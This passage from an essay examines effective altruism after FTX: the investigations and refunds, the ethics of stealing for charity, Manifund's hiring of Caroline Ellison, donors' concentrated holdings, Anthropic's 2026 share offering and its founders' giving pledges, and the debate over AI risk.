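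In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill condemned the fraud. He wrote that the wish to improve the world "in no way justifies fraud", and that anyone who thinks they are the exception is fooling themselves. People inside and outside the movement had worried that someone would misuse its ideas to do harm. MacAskill had thought this unlikely, but he now wrote that he "was probably wrong".

After that he said little in public for more than a year. In *personal reflections on ftx*, a post from April 2024, he says he drafted a blog post soon after the collapse but received strong legal advice not to speak. He still felt "pretty clueless" about what he should have done. His silence may have been prudent, but it meant that the movement's best-known figure was not answering questions about the warnings while people were deciding whether to trust the movement again.

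When MacAskill did speak, he offered an explanation of the crime. The podcaster Sam Harris (2024), in *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, suggested to him that Bankman-Fried was either a cynic who used altruism as cover or a well-meaning gambler whose bets failed. MacAskill rejected both explanations. He had at first feared that somebody would find a spreadsheet with a cost-benefit analysis of fraud, but he had since come to think that nobody had calculated anything and that the underlying vice was hubris.

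Much of MacAskill's evidence concerns the chaos at the companies. In June 2022 their leaders believed that Alameda owed FTX $16 billion, and were apparently elated to learn that a software bug had doubled the figure. They lost track of bank accounts holding hundreds of millions of dollars. They also put about $5.5 billion into investments that they could not sell quickly, risking a run on the whole business for a fairly small gain. MacAskill argues that this risk made no sense even for a ruthless utilitarian. He also cites the business professor Eugene Soltes, who interviewed many white-collar criminals and concluded that they seldom weigh costs and benefits. One executive, for example, passed secrets from a board call to a friend 23 seconds after leaving it.

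This account is convenient for effective altruism, because ideas that encourage people to calculate can hardly be to blame if nobody calculated. It is also partly persuasive, since a careful schemer would have wanted to know where the money was. But we can infer little from bad bookkeeping about what Bankman-Fried was thinking when, according to Ellison, he had her repay Alameda's lenders with deposits. She also testified that he did not believe in rules against lying and stealing. Someone who has already given up those rules can take the money on impulse, without calculating. Hubris fits this reading too, since it would have made him more confident that breaking a rule was for the best.

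### Investigations, refunds and new boards

80,000 Hours retracted its portrayal of Bankman-Fried as a role model, and Rob Wiblin corrected what he had said about diminishing returns. Organisations that had received FTX money faced harder decisions. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, was the most important of these organisations, and its trustees included MacAskill and Beckstead.

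Effective Ventures commissioned an outside investigation from the law firm Mintz in December 2022. A year later, the charity reported that the lawyers had found no evidence that anyone there knew about the fraud, but it did not publish their report, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. The finding answers the most serious accusation, but TIME's sources had made a different one, that leaders had known for years that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy. The published summary did not explain how those leaders had judged the warnings. Longterm Wiki summarises a forum post that called for an independent investigation into this question and complained that the leaders' public statements did not match press reports of what they had known. No such investigation has appeared.

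Britain's Charity Commission opened its own inquiry into Effective Ventures' British arm. It concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and properly to protect the charity after FTX failed, but it found weaknesses in how the charity had handled conflicts of interest before then. The Commission was judging whether the trustees had managed the charity lawfully, so it had no reason to rule on whether the movement should have promoted Bankman-Fried.

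Effective Ventures also agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, which was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Others returned less. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, gave back about $1.7 million of the roughly $4.2 million it had received from the Future Fund, and may have spent another $0.6 million on lawyers, according to figures from Austin Chen, who runs the grantmaking charity Manifund. Refunds helped FTX's creditors, but charities had already spent much of the money, so later donors who had nothing to do with FTX in effect paid for part of the refunds.

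MacAskill and Beckstead also left the boards of Effective Ventures, which decided to break itself up and let its projects become independent. The Centre for Effective Altruism was the last project remaining when it prepared to leave. Chen asked why it was still bothering to leave, and Oscar Howie of the Centre replied that the old structure was complicated and needed two chief executives, one in each country. The breakup also limits the damage that one project's donor can do to the others, because the projects no longer share lawyers and liabilities.

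Zachary Robinson took over Effective Ventures' American arm to deal with the crisis and now heads the Centre. He thought that Effective Ventures and many similar organisations had gone too far in favouring shared values over professional expertise when choosing staff. FTX had made the same mistake in a far more dangerous business. But the new appointments did not reach far outside the old circle. According to a post on the Nonlinear Library, a podcast that reads out forum posts, a former human resources director who had become an operations manager joined the American board. She was experienced, but she worked for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, as Robinson once had. Trustees may find it hard to object to a funder that employs them.

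Effective Ventures also introduced stricter checks on donors. Ordinary checks probably would not have stopped Bankman-Fried, who in 2021 had famous investors, admiring press coverage and no criminal record. Asking the people around him did not work either. MacAskill told Harris that when he asked Nishad Singh in September 2022 whether FTX was in trouble, Singh said no. Singh later testified that he already knew about the missing billions by then. The best information came from former colleagues, who had complained to a few leaders in confidence. To work, a donor check would have needed to collect such complaints, protect the people who made them and give the decision to somebody who did not depend on the donor's money.

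Attendance has recovered. Robinson told AFP, in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), that after several difficult years "We're on an up right now". But the movement's reputation for excusing greed has lasted. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, writes that "promising to give away billions doesn't excuse reckless greed today", and few effective altruists would disagree. Scharpf presents evidence that Bankman-Fried used the ideas as a justification, and better donor checks cannot stop another founder from doing the same.

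### Why not take the money?

The movement's main reply to this kind of criticism is that effective altruism forbids harming people to achieve a good result. MacAskill could point out that he and Pummer had included side constraints in a definition of effective altruism well before FTX failed. But effective altruists also say things that seem to recommend theft.

80,000 Hours estimates that a dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation does as much good as $80 given to random Americans. If the customers of a cryptocurrency exchange are about as well off as the average American, taking $1,000 from one of them and giving it to the foundation would cost the customer $1,000 and do $80,000 worth of good. At $5,500 per life saved, $8 billion would save about 1.45 million lives. No charity could spend that much at that price, but the first few million dollars would still save hundreds of people.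 This raises the question of why the customer should keep the money if the numbers are right.

Serious philosophers have accepted conclusions like this. Peter Unger argued in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) that it can be right to steal from well-off people to save children's lives.

Bankman-Fried did not do what the argument recommends. The Future Fund's $160 million of grants in 2022 came to 2% of the $8 billion shortfall, and most of the missing money had gone into investments, loan repayments and expenses. It is harder to answer the case of a thief who gives everything to the best charities.

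One answer is that thieves get caught. The charity then has to return the money, as Effective Ventures did, and honest donors become less willing to give. How much this matters depends on the odds of getting caught. The table shows how much honest giving a scandal would have to deter, for each dollar stolen, before the theft did more harm than good on average. It assumes that an undetected theft does 80 times as much good as the customer loses, and that the customer gets a full refund if the theft is detected.

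| Chance that someone discovers the theft | Honest donations lost per stolen dollar at which the theft stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | $8.89 |
| 50% | $0.99 |
| 90% | $0.11 |
| 99% | $0.01 |

A theft that will almost certainly be discovered is a bad idea even if the scandal is small. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the scandal would have to cost charities nearly nine times the sum stolen to make the theft a bad idea. This calculation leaves out the customers' distress, the thief's lost career and the wider damage to trust. People deposit money, lend it and hire staff because they expect others not to rob them whenever the expected benefits outweigh the harms. If altruists had a reputation for doing so, no sensible person would let one run an exchange. Including these harms makes theft look much worse, but a critic will notice that each is still weighed against the benefit,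 so a thief who felt sure of never being caught could leave most of them out.

Overconfidence is a better answer, because it applies to the person doing the calculation. Suppose a thief believes the chance of discovery is 10%, and that a scandal would destroy $2 of donations for each dollar stolen. On the table's assumptions, the thief expects each stolen dollar to do about $55 worth of good. If the true chance is 50%, the expected result is about $40 worth of harm. People are likely to make this sort of error when they want the money, admire their own judgement and have to keep the plan secret from anyone who might correct it. MacAskill makes this kind of argument when he says that people who think they are the exception are duping themselves.

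A maximiser might suggest that the thief allow for overconfidence and redo the calculation, but this leaves the same person deciding how much to allow. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that utilitarians should therefore live by firm rules and save their calculations for calm moments when they are choosing those rules. On his view, a good utilitarian running an exchange would not even calculate whether to steal the deposits.

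Still, if someone knew that one secret theft would do more good than harm, a pure maximiser could give no principled reason against it. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called keeping a rule in such a case "rule worship". Henry Sidgwick even accepted that it might be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to recommend openly. Bankman-Fried made much the same point in his 2012 blog post, arguing that following a rule with enough exceptions is the same as having no rule. So the critics are right that a maximiser keeps the rule against theft only because keeping it does more good. Hare replies that people do the most good by keeping the rule without ever checking whether breaking it would be better. This is plausible, but someone who understands why they are not supposed to check may be tempted to do it anyway.

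A side constraint closes the gap in another way. The term comes from Robert Nozick, who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are separate, each with only one life, and that a gain to one does not compensate another who was sacrificed for it. The deposit belongs to the customer. Even if the customer ought to give it away, as Peter Singer might say, that does not entitle the exchange to give it away for them. On this view, the theft is wrong even if nobody ever finds out, and it would still be wrong if the factor were 8,000 instead of 80.

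Few people accept constraints this strict. Most would steal a car to get a dying child to hospital, and many philosophers think a constraint can be overridden when enough is at stake. This is a problem for effective altruists, who often believe the stakes are enormous. If stealing is permissible to save a thousand lives, then a large theft to buy malaria nets is permissible in theory, and so could be a small theft that might prevent human extinction. Anyone who believes in moderate constraints therefore also needs the argument from overconfidence, to explain why people should distrust any calculation that seems to justify a theft.

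Adding constraints to the definition of effective altruism does not settle any of this. A utilitarian who thinks the theft is right can treat the definition as a matter of terminology, and many effective altruists lean towards utilitarianism. Customers are safer if the owner of an exchange cannot access their deposits, whatever the owner believes.

### Manifund and Caroline Ellison

In September 2026 effective altruists had to decide how far to trust one of the people who had taken FTX customers' money, after Manifund, a small charity that matches donors with projects, hired Caroline Ellison. Austin Chen announced the hire in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (2026), a post to which Ellison contributed under the name "Carol". She had received a two-year prison sentence and had left custody in January.

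Chen gave several reasons. He believed in redemption, and Ellison had admitted her guilt, helped creditors recover their money and served her sentence. Manifund was short of capable people, and Ellison had already built a tool that found errors worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars in its records. Chen also liked her blog and felt "a keen debt" to the Future Fund, which had supported his earlier work. One reader objected that most of these reasons were personal, that any competent person in the job could have built the tool, and that Chen did not say whether he had considered anyone else.

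Robinson, replying for the Centre for Effective Altruism, said he believed in second chances, but that a community should not trust someone who has harmed it until that person has earned that trust. He thought Ellison had not earned such a quick move from prison for financial crimes to a job with influence over charitable money. He said the Centre would not give Manifund a platform, such as a recruiting booth at its events, "for the foreseeable future". He added that the Centre would not hire someone recently convicted of financial fraud for a finance job, even if the conviction had no effect on its reputation.

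That last point matters because a movement might reject Ellison only to avoid bad headlines, which did come. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) put her photograph at the top of an attack on the movement's finances. Toon reported in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (2026) that Chen thought the hire might mean "lights out for Manifund". Chen accepted the Centre's decision as "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its work harder.

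There is a strong case for giving Ellison a job, but it doesn't require an employer to put her near donors' money within eight months of her release. She pleaded guilty, testified at length and went to prison, and a society that wants offenders to reform has to let them work afterwards. She is also unlikely to commit the same crime while so many people are watching her. Chen invited the public to inspect Manifund's code, accounts and data, including her own contributions, which is far more than FTX allowed. Still, Ellison could have earned trust more slowly in a job that didn't involve handling money, and Robinson's objection leaves room for that.

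The pseudonym is harder to defend. Ellison started a trial on 13 July and a full-time job on 10 August, and for about two months she helped Manifund's users as "Carol". She did not want a public announcement before she knew whether the job would last, which is understandable. Chen called the pseudonym a "minor deception" and said he still endorsed it. But donors might have wanted to know that a person convicted of misusing customers' money was working on the platform that handled theirs. Nobody has reported that donors lost anything, but they were denied the chance to decide whether to accept the risk, as FTX's customers had been on a vastly larger scale.

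*Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) reports that FTX's estate was suing Manifund and a related company, Manifold Markets, for at least $1,508,000 on behalf of FTX's creditors. The case arose from a $500,000 Future Fund grant for a programme in which successful traders on Manifold chose charities to support. Chen says that Manifund distributed most of the grant, including about $61,000 to GiveWell, and offered to return the rest. Manifund had only about $400,000 free to spend, so he was considering a large personal donation to help settle the case. Piancey thinks that hiring Ellison in these circumstances is a reason to question Chen's judgement. The debt would exist without her, but Manifund would be more convincing about her redemption if it had first settled with the people FTX harmed.

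The movement reacted faster and more openly than it had in 2018. The Centre, its best-known organisation, objected publicly, gave reasons and imposed a penalty within days. But the Centre lost almost nothing by excluding Manifund, which has two full-time staff and, by Chen's estimate, moved about $10 million in a year when the movement as a whole moved between $1 billion and $10 billion. The 2018 complaints concerned a man who was about to become one of the movement's largest donors, and it is much harder to refuse a platform to someone who funds it.

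## Fortunes held in one company, from Meta to Anthropic

Much of effective altruism's money comes from people who got rich on shares in one or two technology companies. They ran a large risk without borrowing or using anyone's deposits. A donor whose fortune is in a single company can lose most of it within a year, and the charities that rely on that donor then have to cut back.

### What concentration costs

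Suppose a diversified fund gains 24% in a good year and loses 8% in a bad one, while shares in one company gain 58% or lose 42%. If good and bad years are equally likely, both investments return 8% a year on average. But after ten good years and ten bad ones, $100 in the fund becomes $373 and $100 in the company's shares becomes $42. Averaged across all possible 20-year runs, $100 grows to $466 in either investment, but the company's average is pulled up by a few very lucky runs.

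A simple formula gives roughly the same answer:

growth = average return − variance ÷ 2

The fund, with a volatility of 16%, typically grows by about 6.7% a year, but the company's volatility of 50% means that it typically shrinks by about 4.5% a year.

How much this matters to a donor depends on their relative risk aversion. With the last term multiplied by that coefficient, the expression gives the guaranteed yearly return that the donor would value as much as the investment.

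| Relative risk aversion | Diversified fund | Single company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.17 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 6.7% | –4.5% |
| 2 | 5.4% | –17.0% |

A small donor can be close to the top row if no other donor owns the same company, because the donor's risk is then independent of other donors' risk. If ten donors each put the same amount into a different company with 50% volatility, and the companies' fortunes are unrelated, the donors' combined wealth has a volatility of about 16%, compared with 50% if all ten own the same company.

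Michael Dickens, who made the most detailed case for borrowing to invest, firmly opposes holding a single asset. He found that between 1960 and 2015 the average large American company's shares had a volatility of 40%, compared with 27% for the very largest companies and 16% for the whole market. Since one company's shares earn no more on average than the market, he thinks a donor who wants more risk should diversify first and then borrow.

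In 2022 Dickens guessed that effective altruists had about $30 billion in concentrated investments. He estimated that moving this money into a global mixture of assets would be worth as much as a guaranteed extra return of 3.7%, or just over $1 billion, a year. He then lowered this to perhaps $500 million or more, because some of the money was probably already spread across American shares.

The estimate uses returns from 1973 to 2013, when bonds did unusually well, and assumes that donors hold $1.60 of assets for each dollar of their own. By Merton's formula, that much leverage suits someone with a relative risk aversion of about 4, the level of a typical household. But less cautious donors also benefit from diversifying. In the table, even a donor with a risk aversion of 0.17 gains 1.9 percentage points a year by switching, or about $570 million a year on $30 billion.

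Dickens makes an exception for founders and employees of small private companies. Other altruists usually can't buy those shares, so holding them can diversify the movement's combined investments. The exception applies only while the holding is a small part of the total.

### Meta and Asana in 2022

For years the movement's largest donors were Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation's money depended heavily on the share prices of those two companies. In 2022 shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell about 64%, and Asana's fell about 82%. Open Philanthropy, which directs the couple's giving, cut its tentative plan for that year's grants to charities recommended by GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million, a few months before FTX collapsed.

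Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023 and made up the whole loss, while Asana's shares ended the year at about a quarter of their price two years earlier. The couple could not have known in 2022 which stock would recover, and a later recovery would have done little for a charity that had already laid off staff.

### Anthropic's shares and pledges

The AI company Anthropic has since created a much larger concentration. It sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later.

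Three large sums for charity depend on that price. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. About half of its employees take part in a donation programme, in which the company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*.

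| Source of money | Value at $87.64 a share | Value after a 64% fall, like Meta's | When the money could start to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $27 billion | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and company match | $70 billion | $25 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledge | $118 billion | $42 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
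| Total | $262 billion | $94 billion | |

The employees' figure relies on a TechCrunch estimate, and the co-founders' pledge is the least certain of the three. Anthropic describes the pledge in its filing as one of several "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Less than a month before the flotation, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. A $6 change in the share price now changes the pledge's value by about $8 billion, roughly as much as Open Philanthropy has directed to charity since 2014.

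The Public Benefit Fund is even more sensitive to a rise in Anthropic's value. The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by half from a set baseline, reportedly the $83 offer price. If the shares reached $124.50, 42% above their price on 23 November, the fund could roughly double.

A small donor can be almost risk-neutral about independent risk, but these holdings are large. If a cause had logarithmic returns and $100 billion from other donors, and the holders of the $262 billion all gave to it, their relative risk aversion as a group would be 0.72, or 0.96 if other donors had only $10 billion. They could lower it by spreading their gifts over more causes, but they hold too much to ignore how Anthropic's share price affects the total funding for those causes.

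### Selling, holding and hedging

Most existing Anthropic shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders cannot sell for up to 365 days, although both bans could end early depending on when the company reports its results. Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, according to Anthropic (2026). If the shares have a volatility of 50%, there is about a 1 in 6 chance that they will be at least 31% lower after 180 days. At the 27% volatility that Dickens found for the largest companies, there is the same chance of a fall of at least about 15%.

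Once they can sell, Dickens would advise them to do so gradually. The co-founders have pledged about 1.3 billion shares, more than Anthropic sold in the offering, so a hurried sale could push down the price. American donors can avoid capital gains tax by donating the shares directly to a charity or to a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later donations. The fund can then sell the shares and diversify before the donor chooses a charity. But it has no deadline for paying the money out, so years can pass before the donation helps anyone.

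Control is a weak reason for Anthropic's co-founders to keep their shares, though it is a common one among founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its flotation, describes a single special share that carries no right to profits but gives the co-founders' jointly owned company 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The co-founders could therefore sell or give away most of their ordinary shares without losing those votes.

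Donors who want to reduce the dangers of AI have a better reason to hold Anthropic shares. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares may be worth more just when safety work most needs money. Effective altruists call this mission hedging. It does not help a donor who wants to buy malaria nets, and it would fail a safety donor too if an accident made the work urgent and ruined Anthropic at the same time.

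Shareholders usually hedge by buying something that pays out if their shares fall, such as an option to sell them at a fixed price. Lock-up agreements commonly forbid this until the ban on selling ends. Donors who own no Anthropic shares are freer to follow Trammell's advice to offset the risks other donors are taking.

Charities and grantmakers are already planning for the money. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment in a larger supply of the mobile phones that recipients need. Its president, Nick Allardice, said he was cautiously optimistic.

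Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That is a sensible lesson from FTX, but a charity with 20 donors who all work at Anthropic still depends on one company. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The share price may therefore also affect how much the movement's main existing funder can give.

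### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a concentrated bet on AI, partly with borrowed money, through Situational Awareness, the hedge fund he launched in 2024. He had previously worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation and then for OpenAI. According to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026), the fund held $45 billion of assets at its peak in July 2026 and reportedly used leverage of up to 400%. Other reports put the fund at $20 billion to $24 billion, probably because they left out assets bought with borrowed money.

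If 400% means $4 of holdings for each $1 of investors' money, a 25% fall in the holdings would erase all of the investors' money. Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, reports that the fund's four largest holdings at the end of March each fell by more than 35% in July. The fund had also bet against software companies such as Adobe, whose shares rose sharply. Its brokers demanded more cash, which it tried to raise by selling private holdings, including Anthropic shares.

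To repay lenders, the fund sold most of its public investments to the trading firm Citadel at a discount. This left it with a little over $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) gives the fund's third-quarter loss and its gain for the year to September. Together these figures imply that $100 invested in January had grown to about $539 by the end of June and was worth $188.50 three months later. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 left. The fund's record still looks excellent to its early investors, which is one reason later investors can learn so little about the risk from a good record.

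Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund would now accept volatility but never "existential risk, even if we are totally wrong". Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund bought AI shares and options again in the autumn. By November he was discussing new loans with banks and looking for a chief risk officer, although he had not made a final decision to borrow.

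Press accounts of the investor letter and the planned relaunch mention no altruistic reason for any of this. The letter justifies the fund's investments with forecasts, including one of superintelligence in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026). Aschenbrenner's old job at FTX's foundation is not evidence that he was borrowing in order to give. The fund better illustrates what can happen to anyone who follows the advice to borrow but ignores the advice to diversify. Unlike FTX's customers, its investors and lenders had at least chosen to deal with a hedge fund.

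### How close Anthropic is to effective altruism

Critics and officials often treat Anthropic as part of the effective altruism movement. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls the company "basically an EA organization" and describes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the first effective altruists. The Trump administration has attacked the movement during a dispute over AI regulation, and in September the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains that many effective altruists work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because they think AI could do enormous good or enormous harm.

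Anthropic's leaders describe a looser connection. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing how to find the charitable causes that "could do the most good". That is close to a definition of effective altruism, though he did not use the term. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it was a bit outdated. She is married to Holden Karnofsky, who helped found GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025.

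Anthropic has strong personal and financial ties to effective altruism, but it is a company that sells AI models, and most of its employees and shareholders have made no commitment to the movement. Not all the pledged money will go to the movement's usual causes. The US Treasury secretary said in November that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for American children.

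### Whether the pledges excuse the wealth

People tend to confuse two accusations against Anthropic's founders. One is that promising to give money away makes an enormous fortune look acceptable. The other is that their business endangers people, which could be true even if they gave away everything.

Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified the "antisocial oligarchy" they wanted. Torres compares the movement's leaders to televangelists who preach modesty and live in luxury. The evidence includes a country house near Oxford that Effective Ventures bought for $18.5 million, and a publicity budget for one of MacAskill's books that Torres puts at $10 million.

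The co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their fortunes counts against the charge that they are hoarding wealth. At $87.64 a share, each has about $21 billion and would keep about $4 billion. That is still a vast sum, but if they kept their promise, their combined donations would be one of the largest transfers of private wealth to charity in history.

But they have not kept it yet, and they can change their minds. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The special voting share also gives Gyauch-Lewis's argument some force, because the founders can give away their money and keep most of their power. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely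 run the company indefinitely and can, together with the employees, overrule the trust.

Research on moral licensing gives little reason to think that signing a pledge makes people behave worse, but a pledge may make others less critical of them. The safest response is to give no credit for a pledge until the money reaches a charity. For Anthropic's founders, it becomes possible to check this in 2027.

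Jacob Davis, writing in Jacobin, counts about $840 million of grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. He argues that the movement mainly pays for conferences, fellowships and jobs for people like its own members. He also thinks AI safety no longer meets the movement's own tests, because nobody has a reliable plan for making AI safe and a company devoted to AI safety is worth $1.5 trillion.

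His figures show that a typical dollar from the movement's largest funder does not buy bednets, but his point about neglect is weaker. Investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion because they expect it to sell AI, and very little of that sum is available for research into whether AI is safe. Many of the researchers paid to do that work are effective altruists. This does not make the work useless, since every field pays its researchers, but it does mean that funders and recipients often know each other. The movement's experience with Bankman-Fried is a good reason to want outsiders to check the results.

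### Whether the business endangers other people

Scharpf makes both accusations in her essay on "moral laundering", and the one about danger is more serious. She points out that Anthropic refused this year to drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons when the Pentagon demanded it. Yet Anthropic warned investors in a filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies have such a risk to disclose, though the warning is partly a legal precaution because companies must disclose serious risks.

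Anthropic's usual defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. This is MacAskill's replaceability argument on a much larger scale, and it has the same weakness, since it works only if Anthropic does less harm than whoever would have taken its place and does not make the others go faster. Davis argues that research meant to make AI safer has often made it more capable too. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI help build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

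A rough calculation shows that donations can't settle this. At $5,500 per life, $262 billion would save about 48 million people, although no charity could spend that much at that price. With more than 8 billion people alive, a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of human extinction would cause as many deaths on average. If Anthropic raises the risk by more than that, its founders' donations cannot make up for it. If it lowers the risk by as much, its existence does more good than all its donations could. People who disagree about Anthropic mostly disagree about whether it raises or lowers the risk and by how much, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

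Anthropic's shareholders chose to invest and can sell, but most of the people an AI disaster would hurt own no shares and never agreed to the risk. The founders can't get permission from 8 billion people, so any consent would have to come through governments. Mowshowitz understands the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.
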